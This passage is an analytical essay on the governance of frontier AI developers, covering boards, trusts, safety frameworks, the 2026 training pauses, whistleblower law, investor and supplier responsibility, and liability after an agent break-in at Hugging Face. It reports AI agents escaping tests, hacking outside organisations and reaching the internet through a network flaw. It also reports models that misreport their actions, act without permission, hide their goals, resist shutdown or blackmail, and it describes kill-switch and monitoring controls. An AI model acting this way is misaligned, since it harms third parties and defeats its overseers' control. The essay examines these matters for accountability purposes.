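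The attorneys general come closer to Bovens's idea of a forum than anyone inside OpenAI. Under the California memorandum, members of a Foundation committee make themselves available to the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a cut in its own rights. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the Foundation's expense, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. These terms let a specific public body ask questions, form a judgement and go to court, but they mainly protect OpenAI's structure and do not require the company to tell the attorney general before it trains or releases a dangerous model.

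OpenAI is reportedly planning a stock market listing for 2027 or sooner, which would test the Foundation's voting rights and the committee's contract. Not For Private Gain calls on OpenAI to confirm that both would survive. Most changes to the Foundation's rights would need its written approval, which protects it from the company but not from its own directors, most of whom also serve the company.

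Nobody has a comparable power to decide whether AGI has arrived. Under OpenAI's earlier structure, the nonprofit's board had that power. The expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to set up then briefly took over the commercial side of the question. The memorandum requires the company to publish its charter, but does not name anyone to decide when the charter's promise to stand aside for a safety-conscious rival applies. Altman has said he expects that by the end of 2026 OpenAI will have an internal system he would call AGI. Calling it that would have no consequences under the memorandum.

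### How Anthropic's Trust elects directors

Anthropic gave an independent body the power to choose some of its directors but not to approve models. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust has five trustees with backgrounds in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy, and its rules are meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. Only the Trust holds Class T shares, which let it elect and remove those directors.

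The Long-Term Benefit Trust's share of Anthropic's board grew in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. Anthropic announced in 2026 that the Trust had gained its majority with the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis.

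Suppose the trustees wanted to stop a training run and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, did not. The trustees could advise him and the board, which is part of their role. If that failed, they would need the directors they had elected to vote for a halt or dismiss him. Those directors would not have to obey the trustees, because their duties are to the company. The trustees could replace any who refused, but this process could take weeks, and the run would continue in the meantime.

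AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic's stockholders can apparently overrule, change or abolish the Trust, and that the company had not published the details. In 2023, Anthropic described this power as a failsafe that requires a large supermajority, with the required share rising as the Trust gains power. The failsafe is a reasonable precaution against trustees who behave badly, but it may also let the largest investors remove a Trust that costs them too much.

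The critique predates the Trust's board majority, so the Trust is probably stronger now. It does well on the consequences part of Bovens's test because it can remove directors. It does worse on openness because the public has seen no dispute in which it overruled management. Anthropic's staff could also threaten to leave, as OpenAI's did, and many of them own shares.

### From a test result to a duty

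Directors cannot examine every model, so they rely on a published policy called a safety framework. In it, the company names a danger, such as a model that can find and exploit unknown security flaws, and sets a threshold for it. Staff test each new model. If a model crosses the threshold, the company must put certain safeguards in place before releasing it or, at the highest level, before developing it further.

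Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, staff rated a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The company could release a model only if it scored medium or below after safeguards, and develop it further only if it scored high or below. MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023) reported that an internal group would review the evidence, leadership would decide, and the board could veto the decision.

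The rule is not automatic, because people have to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. They can also change the rule. In the April 2025 version, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI may also relax a requirement if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. This provision writes the "others would do it anyway" defence into the policy, with more conditions than that defence usually carries.

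OpenAI's handling of Astra showed how much discretion remains. The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to stop developing a model that reached the Critical level. The company had intended to write safeguards for that level before any model reached it, but had not done so by August 2026, when early tests suggested that Astra might qualify. OpenAI paused some work on the model and began rewriting the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, declared the model Critical for cybersecurity, and two days later the company began releasing it with stronger safeguards.

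Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised those safeguards when it needed them. The safeguards may still have been good, and OpenAI did slow down to build them. But a threshold restrains a company much less if the company writes the requirements after it has seen the result and has a product waiting to be released.

In May 2026, OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with Californian and European law. Breaking it can bring penalties in California, but its promises are weaker than those that carry no legal penalty. According to Not For Private Gain, it omits the commitment to stop development at the Critical level, states only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input, and largely covers models released to customers. The attack on Hugging Face, by contrast, came from tests inside the company.

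Anthropic has gone further in rewriting its own promise. Its September 2023 policy committed it to pause training if a model's capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment for cases where Anthropic lacks a significant lead over its competitors. In its place, Anthropic promised to publish safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and regular Risk Reports on its models.

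Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company would help nobody by stopping while its competitors carried on. Chris Painter of METR thought the change was reasonable but took it as a sign that methods for assessing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also warned that without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually without setting off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument has some force, since pausing alone would put any company at a disadvantage. It also implies that Anthropic would have kept the old promise only while doing so required little sacrifice. The new version states this more openly, but it lets Anthropic decide whether its own lead is significant, which is another judgement the company can make in its own favour. Under the rules in force since 2024, the board could approve such a change after consulting the Trust, without the agreement of any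 outside body.

### The pauses of 2026

Later that year, both companies stopped some of their work anyway. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the company's August slowdown to the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. For two weeks, the company had paused the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it held back its largest training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

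OpenAI stopped work again after a model in training used a flaw in the network settings on 20 September to get limited internet access and contact an outside chatbot. The company suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

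A few days before that restart, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing demanding tasks without help, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that it did worse in tests of alignment. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that might be unsafe. Jain said there was a trade-off, because a model that stays strictly within its limits may also give up too easily at an obstacle.

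The company made all of these decisions about its own work, mostly based on its own tests and monitors. It has not said publicly whether the safety committee ordered the shelving, asked for it or only heard about it. Outsiders also did not get the data they would need to check whether GPT-6.1 Astra was much worse than the model OpenAI was already selling.

OpenAI gave up a release a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new models. That decision counts in favour of self-governance. No regulator knew enough to order it, and a court would have taken months. The people closest to a model see its faults first, and this time they acted on them.

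OpenAI gave up less than it appears, though, because it already had GPT-6 Astra on the market and had added two more GPT-6 models the week before. It was also under investigation and had publicly endorsed a slower pace, so releasing a model it knew was more deceptive would have been embarrassing. The decision is weak evidence of what the company would do if the unsafe model were its only answer to a rival's breakthrough.

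A decision against release also doesn't settle what happens inside the company. "When we ship it to users, we have an extremely high bar," Jain said in a statement quoted in Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. She also said that development inside the company should be safe. But the attack on Hugging Face involved no release, so the internal standard matters at least as much as the one for customers.

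According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its advisory group and overseen by the safety committee. The word "may" leaves it unclear whether anyone independent of the project has to agree.

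OpenAI has also made stopping much easier than it was in June. Its new system, Control Room, gives every research job an identification number and checks that the job still has permission before a model can produce output for it. A researcher or an automated monitor can withdraw the permission, and the output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room itself fails, the models it covers stop. Somebody still has to decide to stop the job, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system and has not disclosed how often anyone has used it.

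### Employees who object

The person who can stop the work is often an employee with no board seat. The code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, requires members to report signs of risk that could lead to harm. It says they may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing, but warns that misguided reports can also do harm.

The philosopher Richard De George proposed a stricter test in 1981, after studying the engineers who worked on the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a collision. He thought an employee may go public if the product threatens serious harm, she has told her superior, and she has tried every channel within the company. She has a duty to do so only if she also has documents that would convince an impartial observer and good reason to think that going public will prevent the harm.

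An AI researcher will seldom meet those last two conditions. The evidence is usually in confidential logs, and experts may disagree about what it means. De George's test also assumes there is time to go through every channel, which there may not be when agents can break into another company over a weekend. Most employees therefore have a duty to report early inside the company, refuse to sign off on work they think is unsafe, and keep a record. Some will resign. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, saying that companies were racing towards superintelligence without the means to control it, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI nomina Paul Christiano nel comitato sicurezza modelli*. A resignation can draw attention to a danger, but it also removes someone who might have objected from inside the company.

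Employees have had reason to fear speaking out. In May 2024, Vox reported that departing OpenAI staff risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign agreements not to criticise the company. Altman apologised, and OpenAI released former employees from the agreements.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. A developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the company, send them monthly updates, and pass their reports to officers and directors at least every quarter. This could give directors information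 that management has not filtered, and it gives the attorney general a source inside the company, so both could ask about problems they might otherwise not hear about.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models may not qualify. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An OpenAI researcher who noticed agents setting up message boards in May 2026 would have had trouble showing that harm on either scale was likely.

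## What investors and suppliers answer for

A developer needs other people's money and chips to train a frontier model, so investors and suppliers may share moral responsibility for any harm it does. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife is not to blame if the customer stabs somebody, unless the customer had said he planned to. AI's funders and suppliers fall between these two cases, because the developers do not intend any harm but have told their backers that it could happen.

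### Causing, contributing and being linked

The best-known test for such cases comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. John Ruggie, a Harvard political scientist, drafted them, and the UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011. They are not binding law. They cover possible future harm as well as past harm and distinguish three levels of involvement.

| Involvement | An AI example | What the business should do |
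|---|---|---|
| Causing harm | A developer's agents break into another company | Stop or prevent the harm, and help to repair it |
| Contributing to it | An investor insists on a release date that leaves no time for safety tests | Stop its own contribution, use its leverage to reduce the remaining harm, and help to repair it |
| Being directly linked to it | A cloud provider's ordinary service ran the model | Use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship |

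Leverage here means the ability to change the behaviour of whoever is causing the harm. The more severe the harm, the sooner a business should see improvement or consider ending the relationship.

A business that is only linked to a harm has no duty to repair it, so funders have a motive to claim they are only linked. In 2017 the Thun Group, a group of large banks, argued that banks would not generally contribute to harm caused by their clients. Ruggie replied that contribution and linkage lie on a continuum. A bank's position depends on how far it enabled, encouraged or motivated the harm, whether it knew or should have known about the harm, and what it did to prevent it. A funder that ignores clear warnings can therefore move from linkage to contribution even if it provides no more money.

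The Principles were a response to harms such as forced labour, where an investor can see a pattern of abuse and then press for change. With AGI, the worst harm might happen only once, so funders would have to use their leverage before there is any abuse to point to.

### Who pays, and what they can decide

Investors have concentrated heavily on two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. About half of the $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that California attracted in 2026 was linked to them, according to an August report cited in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic soars 34% to US$2 trillion valuation on Wall Street debut* reports that Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

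These sums have bought very little formal control.

| Developer | Main sources of money | Who controls the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amazon (14.7%), Google (13.7%), venture funds and stock-market investors | The founders have 50.1% of ordinary votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most directors |
| OpenAI | Microsoft (about 27% in October 2025, before later funding rounds), SoftBank and other investors | The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors |
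| xAI | SpaceX, which raised $86 billion at its own listing in June 2026 | Elon Musk |
| Google DeepMind | Mostly Alphabet's own revenue | Larry Page and Sergey Brin |
| Meta | Mostly its own revenue | Mark Zuckerberg |

Amazon and Google hold Anthropic's Class N shares, which have the same financial rights as ordinary shares but carry no votes, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Amazon's stake could reach 23.8% if it converted all its notes, but it has kept to a cap on its ownership.

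The public cannot see everyone who has invested in Anthropic. The prospectus lists only Amazon and Alphabet as significant shareholders, because Anthropic did not have to name holders below 5% who were not selling shares. It does not list the investment firm ICONIQ Capital, although Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* puts ICONIQ's stake at about $17 billion.

### Five kinds of backer

A venture fund that buys a small stake and leaves the managers alone is usually only linked to any harm the company causes. It has the most leverage before it signs, when it can ask the company to accept outside testing or report incidents promptly. If it later presses the company to cut those tests, it contributes to any harm that results.

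Amazon does much more than own shares in Anthropic. If it only held shares without votes, it too would be only linked, but Anthropic has also agreed to spend at least $110 billion with it by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors" in a passage quoted in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Any assessment of Amazon's responsibility has to count all of these roles together.

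Chip maker Nvidia committed $10 billion to Anthropic's non-voting shares, as did Google, in a $26 billion sale to seven chip and cloud companies, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $86 billion renting Nvidia chips from two smaller cloud firms, so some of Nvidia's investment may come back to it as sales. A company that finances its customer helps decide how much that customer can build, but Nvidia's investment probably had little effect here because Anthropic already had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June, according to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

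**Cloud providers** are the closest to contributing. Their machines run the training, and their online marketplaces brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic has warned investors that checks on customers vary with how they access its models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If a criminal got access because a marketplace checked its customers less carefully than Anthropic does, the provider would have contributed through its own carelessness.

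A **bank** can lend money or act as an underwriter, which sells a company's new shares to investors. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by the commentator capefearadvisors, describes a separate entity that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. The entity has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, a chip company, has guaranteed $29 billion of it. That guarantee gives the lenders less reason to ask what Anthropic does with the chips, because Broadcom will repay most of the money if Anthropic cannot. Underwriters have to ask more questions, since American law lets investors sue them over a misleading prospectus. But those questions concern what investors need to know, and the banks that sold Anthropic's shares split a $550 million fee, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

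Anthropic also helps fund a rival. It has agreed to pay SpaceX, which owns xAI, up to $120.5 billion for computing, at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready. These payments weaken Anthropic's case for building AI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, unless it thinks the extra computing helps it more than the money helps xAI.

### Why limited liability encourages risk

Shareholders can normally lose only what they paid for their shares, a rule called limited liability. Someone who bought 100 Anthropic shares at the offer price of $83 can lose at most $8,300, however much damage the company does to other people.

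Suppose a company with $10 billion in assets has to choose between two plans. The careful plan is certain to earn $2 billion. The fast plan has a 90% chance of earning $5 billion and a 10% chance of causing $100 billion of harm to outsiders.

| | Careful plan | Fast plan |
|---|---|---|
| Average result for shareholders | $2 billion gain | $3.5 billion gain |
| Average result for everyone, including victims | $2 billion gain | $5.5 billion loss |

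If the disaster happens, the victims can recover the company's $10 billion and must bear the other $90 billion themselves. The shareholders therefore weigh a 10% chance of losing $10 billion, or $1 billion on average, against an average profit of $4.5 billion. They prefer the fast plan, even though it is much worse for people overall.

The more a company is worth, the more its owners have to lose from a disaster. Anthropic's outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of their first day of trading, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. But most of that value comes from profits investors expect in the future. A disaster could destroy those expectations and leave nothing for the victims, so a high share price does more to discourage accidents than to ensure victims are compensated.

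Investors have no financial reason to avoid a company because it might cause the worst accident, one in which AI kills everyone. As thezvi points out, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. The same is true of every other investment.

In *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman proposed that shareholders pay for harm the company could not cover, in proportion to their stakes. In the example, someone with 10% of the shares would owe $9 billion. California had a similar rule until 1931, which made shareholders liable for their share of a company's debts. Critics reply that rich investors would move their shares to people or countries from which courts could not collect. The rule would also make it risky to own a few shares in many companies, which is how most people now save for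 retirement. It would be easier to apply to a few large corporate shareholders, who are also best able to find out what a developer is doing.

### What listing on the stock market changes

To sell shares to the public in the United States, a company files a registration statement, known as an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue if the S-1 misstates something important or leaves out something needed to keep it from being misleading. After listing, the company must publish results every quarter and report certain major events promptly.

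Anthropic's S-1, filed on 26 October 2026, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The company warned of ordinary business problems, but also of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and of models that might resist being shut down or blackmail people to stay in operation. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also told investors its models write much of its code and do a growing part of its safety research. Misaligned models could therefore undermine the work meant to detect them. Some have become better at hiding their goals, and Anthropic said its ability to measure how aligned they are "may decline as a result". It added that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe.

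These statements are unusually frank, but their legal purpose is to protect investors and the company. American courts treat a fact as important if a reasonable investor would care about it, so harm to the public counts only through its effect on the investment. A clear warning also makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that the company misled them. The cover page of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate, and the agency did not have to decide whether the models were safe.

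Disclosure can reduce a danger if it leads somebody to act. Investors could have refused to buy or demanded a lower price, but Anthropic's shares opened 34% above the offer price. People who live with the risk but own no shares had no comparable choice. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that AI needs a second prospectus because the one for investors contains little about the risks to everyone else. A second prospectus would help only if some public body could question its contents and respond.

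thezvi criticises the filing from the opposite direction. He thinks Anthropic played down the danger, treated misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and tried to look like a normal company. He also reads it as telling investors that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless its models can take over the work of improving themselves. If he is right, investors have paid for one of the activities that the risk section warns about.

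Listing changes who can sue. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce Anthropic's duty, as a public benefit corporation, to weigh the public's interests alongside profit. They need 2% of the shares if the company is unlisted, or about $26 billion worth at Anthropic's first closing price, but only $2 million worth if it is listed. Courts give directors wide discretion in such cases, but a small charity or pension fund could now bring one.

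### Investors who say they can neither know nor control enough

Most of the new owners will have tiny stakes. Intropic, a firm that analyses stock indexes, estimates that funds that automatically follow an index will buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of 2026. A teacher whose pension is in one of these funds did not choose to invest in Anthropic and may not know that she has. She seems to lack both control and foresight, the two conditions for blame.

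That is a good excuse for the teacher, but a much weaker one for anyone who chose to buy at the listing, after 93 pages of warnings. OpenAI's backers have had warnings too, since California is now suing the company and alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable".

Lack of control is a stronger defence. Ordinary Class A shares carry 49.9% of the votes, and any four of Anthropic's seven voting founders can decide how to cast the other 50.1%, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*, so ordinary shareholders cannot stop a training run by voting. But investors who bought at the listing chose to provide their money, and nearly all the proceeds went to Anthropic because about 956 million of the 980 million shares sold were new. Someone who later buys shares from another investor gives the company no money directly and bears less responsibility for what it builds.

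A big investor also cannot use its lack of control as an excuse if it agreed to that arrangement. There is a good reason Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes, since it would be worrying if they had votes at a company they compete with. But they could have asked for safety conditions in their contracts instead.

Fund managers can act for savers who cannot act alone. Norway's oil fund owned less than 1% of POSCO, a Korean steel company accused of threatening villagers' rights in India. In 2013, the Norwegian body that hears complaints under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies decided that even such a small shareholder had to look for human rights risks and try to reduce them. A fund that cannot sell its shares in a company because it follows an index can still question the company's managers, publish their answers and work with other funds.

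### Funding a developer to make it safer

Some backers have funded AI development because they were worried about it. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, especially the chance to influence OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

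Open Philanthropy's grant was nearly a quarter of the roughly $130.5 million that OpenAI later said it had received in donations. The grant also gave Open Philanthropy access, because it came with a board seat for Karnofsky, and a director can ask questions that a donor cannot. It is harder to tell how much the grant changed what OpenAI did. OpenAI's 2018 charter included promises about safety, but many of its own staff wanted those too. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion, more than 30 times the grant, and Open Philanthropy's money mattered far less after that. Karnofsky left the board in 2021.

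Under the Guiding Principles' test, general funding for a frontier developer comes close to contributing to any harm the developer causes, whatever the donor's motive. Good intentions count in the donor's favour only if the donor has real influence over the developer. Open Philanthropy could not have known in 2017 what would happen, and it was open about its reasoning. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. That openness was commendable, but a funder so close to the people it pays should ask someone else to judge whether the grant is working. It should also decide in advance what would make it stop funding the developer or give up its board seat.

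### Suppliers' power to refuse

Suppliers can stop a company more quickly than its shareholders can. Amazon's cloud business cut off the social network Parler in January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance. A frontier developer would be harder to drop, because it pays far more and has long contracts. The three largest cloud companies also sell AI models of their own, so a refusal on safety grounds could be used to hurt a competitor. Suppliers would need to publish the conditions for cutting off a customer, preferably with an outside body to judge whether the customer had broken them.

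Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a more routine use of this power in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). Cloud providers would check the identity of anyone buying enough computing to train a frontier model, as banks already have to do with their customers. They could spot these buyers from the chips and hours billed, without reading any code, and would keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule covering foreign customers, but it had not adopted it when the Biden administration ended a year later.

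These checks would make it harder to train a dangerous model in secret. A customer could try to split the work among several providers, so the providers or the government would have to compare records. The checks would do less about the best-known developers, whose identities are already known. Checking OpenAI's identity, for example, would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Providers would have to monitor the conduct of such customers, for example by requiring them to report promptly when agents escape from a test.

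Suppliers could also make it cheaper to stop. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft about $252 billion under contracts that require payment "regardless of actual usage", according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. A long pause would reduce Anthropic's income without reducing those payments. If the suppliers agreed to postpone payments during a pause that an independent evaluator had judged necessary, they would be using their leverage much as the Guiding Principles recommend.

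## Who pays for harm under liability law

Shareholders lose money over an accident only if somebody can make the company pay for it. If an AI agent damages the computers of someone who has no contract with the developer, that person has to rely on tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for wrongful harm to others. The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI agents, according to the law firm Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), so claimants have to use doctrines that courts developed for railways, reservoirs and consumer goods.

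| Doctrine | What the claimant must prove | Where an AI agent causes trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The defendant owed her a duty of care, took less than reasonable care, and so caused an injury the law recognises | It is hard to say what care was reasonable for a model nobody has run before |
| Product liability | The defendant supplied a product with a defect or an inadequate warning, which caused the harm | Software may not count as a product, and developers do not sell models they are still testing |
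| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | The activity is dangerous even when everyone takes care, is not in common use, and caused the harm | Courts keep the category small and mostly apply it to physical harm |
| Public nuisance | The defendant unreasonably interfered with a right that the whole public shares | It is unclear whether secure computer networks are such a right |

### What each doctrine requires

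In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability *P* of the accident times the loss *L*. Suppose monitoring a test would cost $2 million and prevent a break-in that has a 10% chance of happening and would cost outsiders $50 million. The expected loss is $5 million, so skipping the monitoring is careless.

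With a new model, the hard number to estimate is *P*, the probability of harm. But a developer can't defend itself just by showing that its rivals were no more careful. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to pick up weather warnings, though few owners supplied them at the time. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that AI companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems because agents do too much, too fast, for people to supervise in detail. Even if every developer does this, a court could decide that it is not enough.

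A negligence claim can also fail because the claimant's loss is purely financial. In 2019 California's Supreme Court rejected claims by businesses near Los Angeles that had lost customers when a gas leak drove residents from their homes, because the leak had not injured anyone at the businesses or damaged their property. Claims by shops that lost a week's sales because an AI agent crashed their payment provider would probably fail for the same reason.

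Victims also bear some of the harm even when courts apply the negligence rule correctly. A developer that takes every precaution Hand's formula requires owes nothing if an agent escapes anyway. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from agents.

Product liability avoids part of this problem, because since the 1960s American courts have held sellers liable for many defective products without proof of carelessness. But in design cases, many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. For an AI model, that could mean proving that different training would have prevented the behaviour, and the company holds most of the evidence. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge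 in Florida let a mother bring product claims over a chatbot that her son had used before his suicide, but the ruling was preliminary.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, says that agents are products and that companies should pay when they make them recklessly. That works for agents that customers buy, but much less well for the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never meant to sell the research model that did most of the damage.

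The English case *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868) is the usual starting point for strict liability for dangerous activities. A mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and he had to pay although he had not been careless himself. Courts now apply the rule to activities such as blasting. Strict liability gives a company a reason to do less of a dangerous activity as well as to do it carefully, because the company must pay even for accidents it could not reasonably have prevented. Under negligence, a careful company would not have to pay for those accidents, however many dangerous tests it ran.

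American judges are reluctant to extend the rule. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply it to a chemical company whose toxic cargo had leaked from a railway car near Chicago, because careful handling would have prevented the leak. Under that reasoning, an AI developer that says better monitoring would have stopped an attack weakens the case for strict liability but comes close to admitting negligence.

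Public nuisance law began with wrongs such as blocking a highway, but state and local governments have since used it against whole industries. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for homes when they knew it was dangerous, and in 2019 they settled for $305 million. In 2021, however, Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, saying that nuisance law did not cover the sale of lawful products. An AI developer's exposure may therefore depend heavily on which state sues it.

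### Why hacking law may reach nobody

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face attack, they would read like an indictment containing a confession. They would not work as an indictment of OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law.

The Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. Some of its offences require only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. Under the Justice Department's policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. The agents are not legal persons, so prosecutors cannot charge them, and nobody at OpenAI directed the attack or knew about it while it was happening. Leonard Bailey, who used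 to run the department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the current law, according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

Someone who tells an AI agent to break into a bank's computers is as guilty as someone who uses any other tool to do it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, so it leaves a gap only when nobody gave such an instruction. Victims can sue under the Act over losses of at least $5,000, but they must also prove intent.

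Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that after several such incidents, a company would at least be acting knowingly if another occurred. Repeated break-ins are good evidence of recklessness but weaker evidence of intent. Suppose each test has a 1% chance of ending in a break-in, and a company runs 500 tests in a year. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. The company can be almost certain that its agents will hack somebody that year without expecting it from any particular test. Courts have generally not treated this statistical certainty as intent. If they did, a firm that builds enough skyscrapers would be found to intend the deaths of some of its workers.

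Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says agents could do things that would be crimes for a human while "no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is a fair description of the hacking statute but too pessimistic about civil law as a whole, since a victim who cannot prove intent may still be able to prove carelessness.

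### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed suit in San Francisco Superior Court against the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. He used two legal theories that do not depend on the hacking statute.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models could behave destructively and deceptively, removed their safeguards for experiments, and ran them in a flawed environment. It alleges that, at the same time, the company was assuring the public that it ran these experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack and broke its own internal policies.

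The state presents the attack as part of a pattern, saying that OpenAI's agents also got into software databases, public websites and foreign government databases containing health information. According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

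The first theory is consumer protection. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. A statement can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to. The state could therefore win on this point by showing that OpenAI's assurances about its tests were misleading. The attack would serve mainly as evidence.

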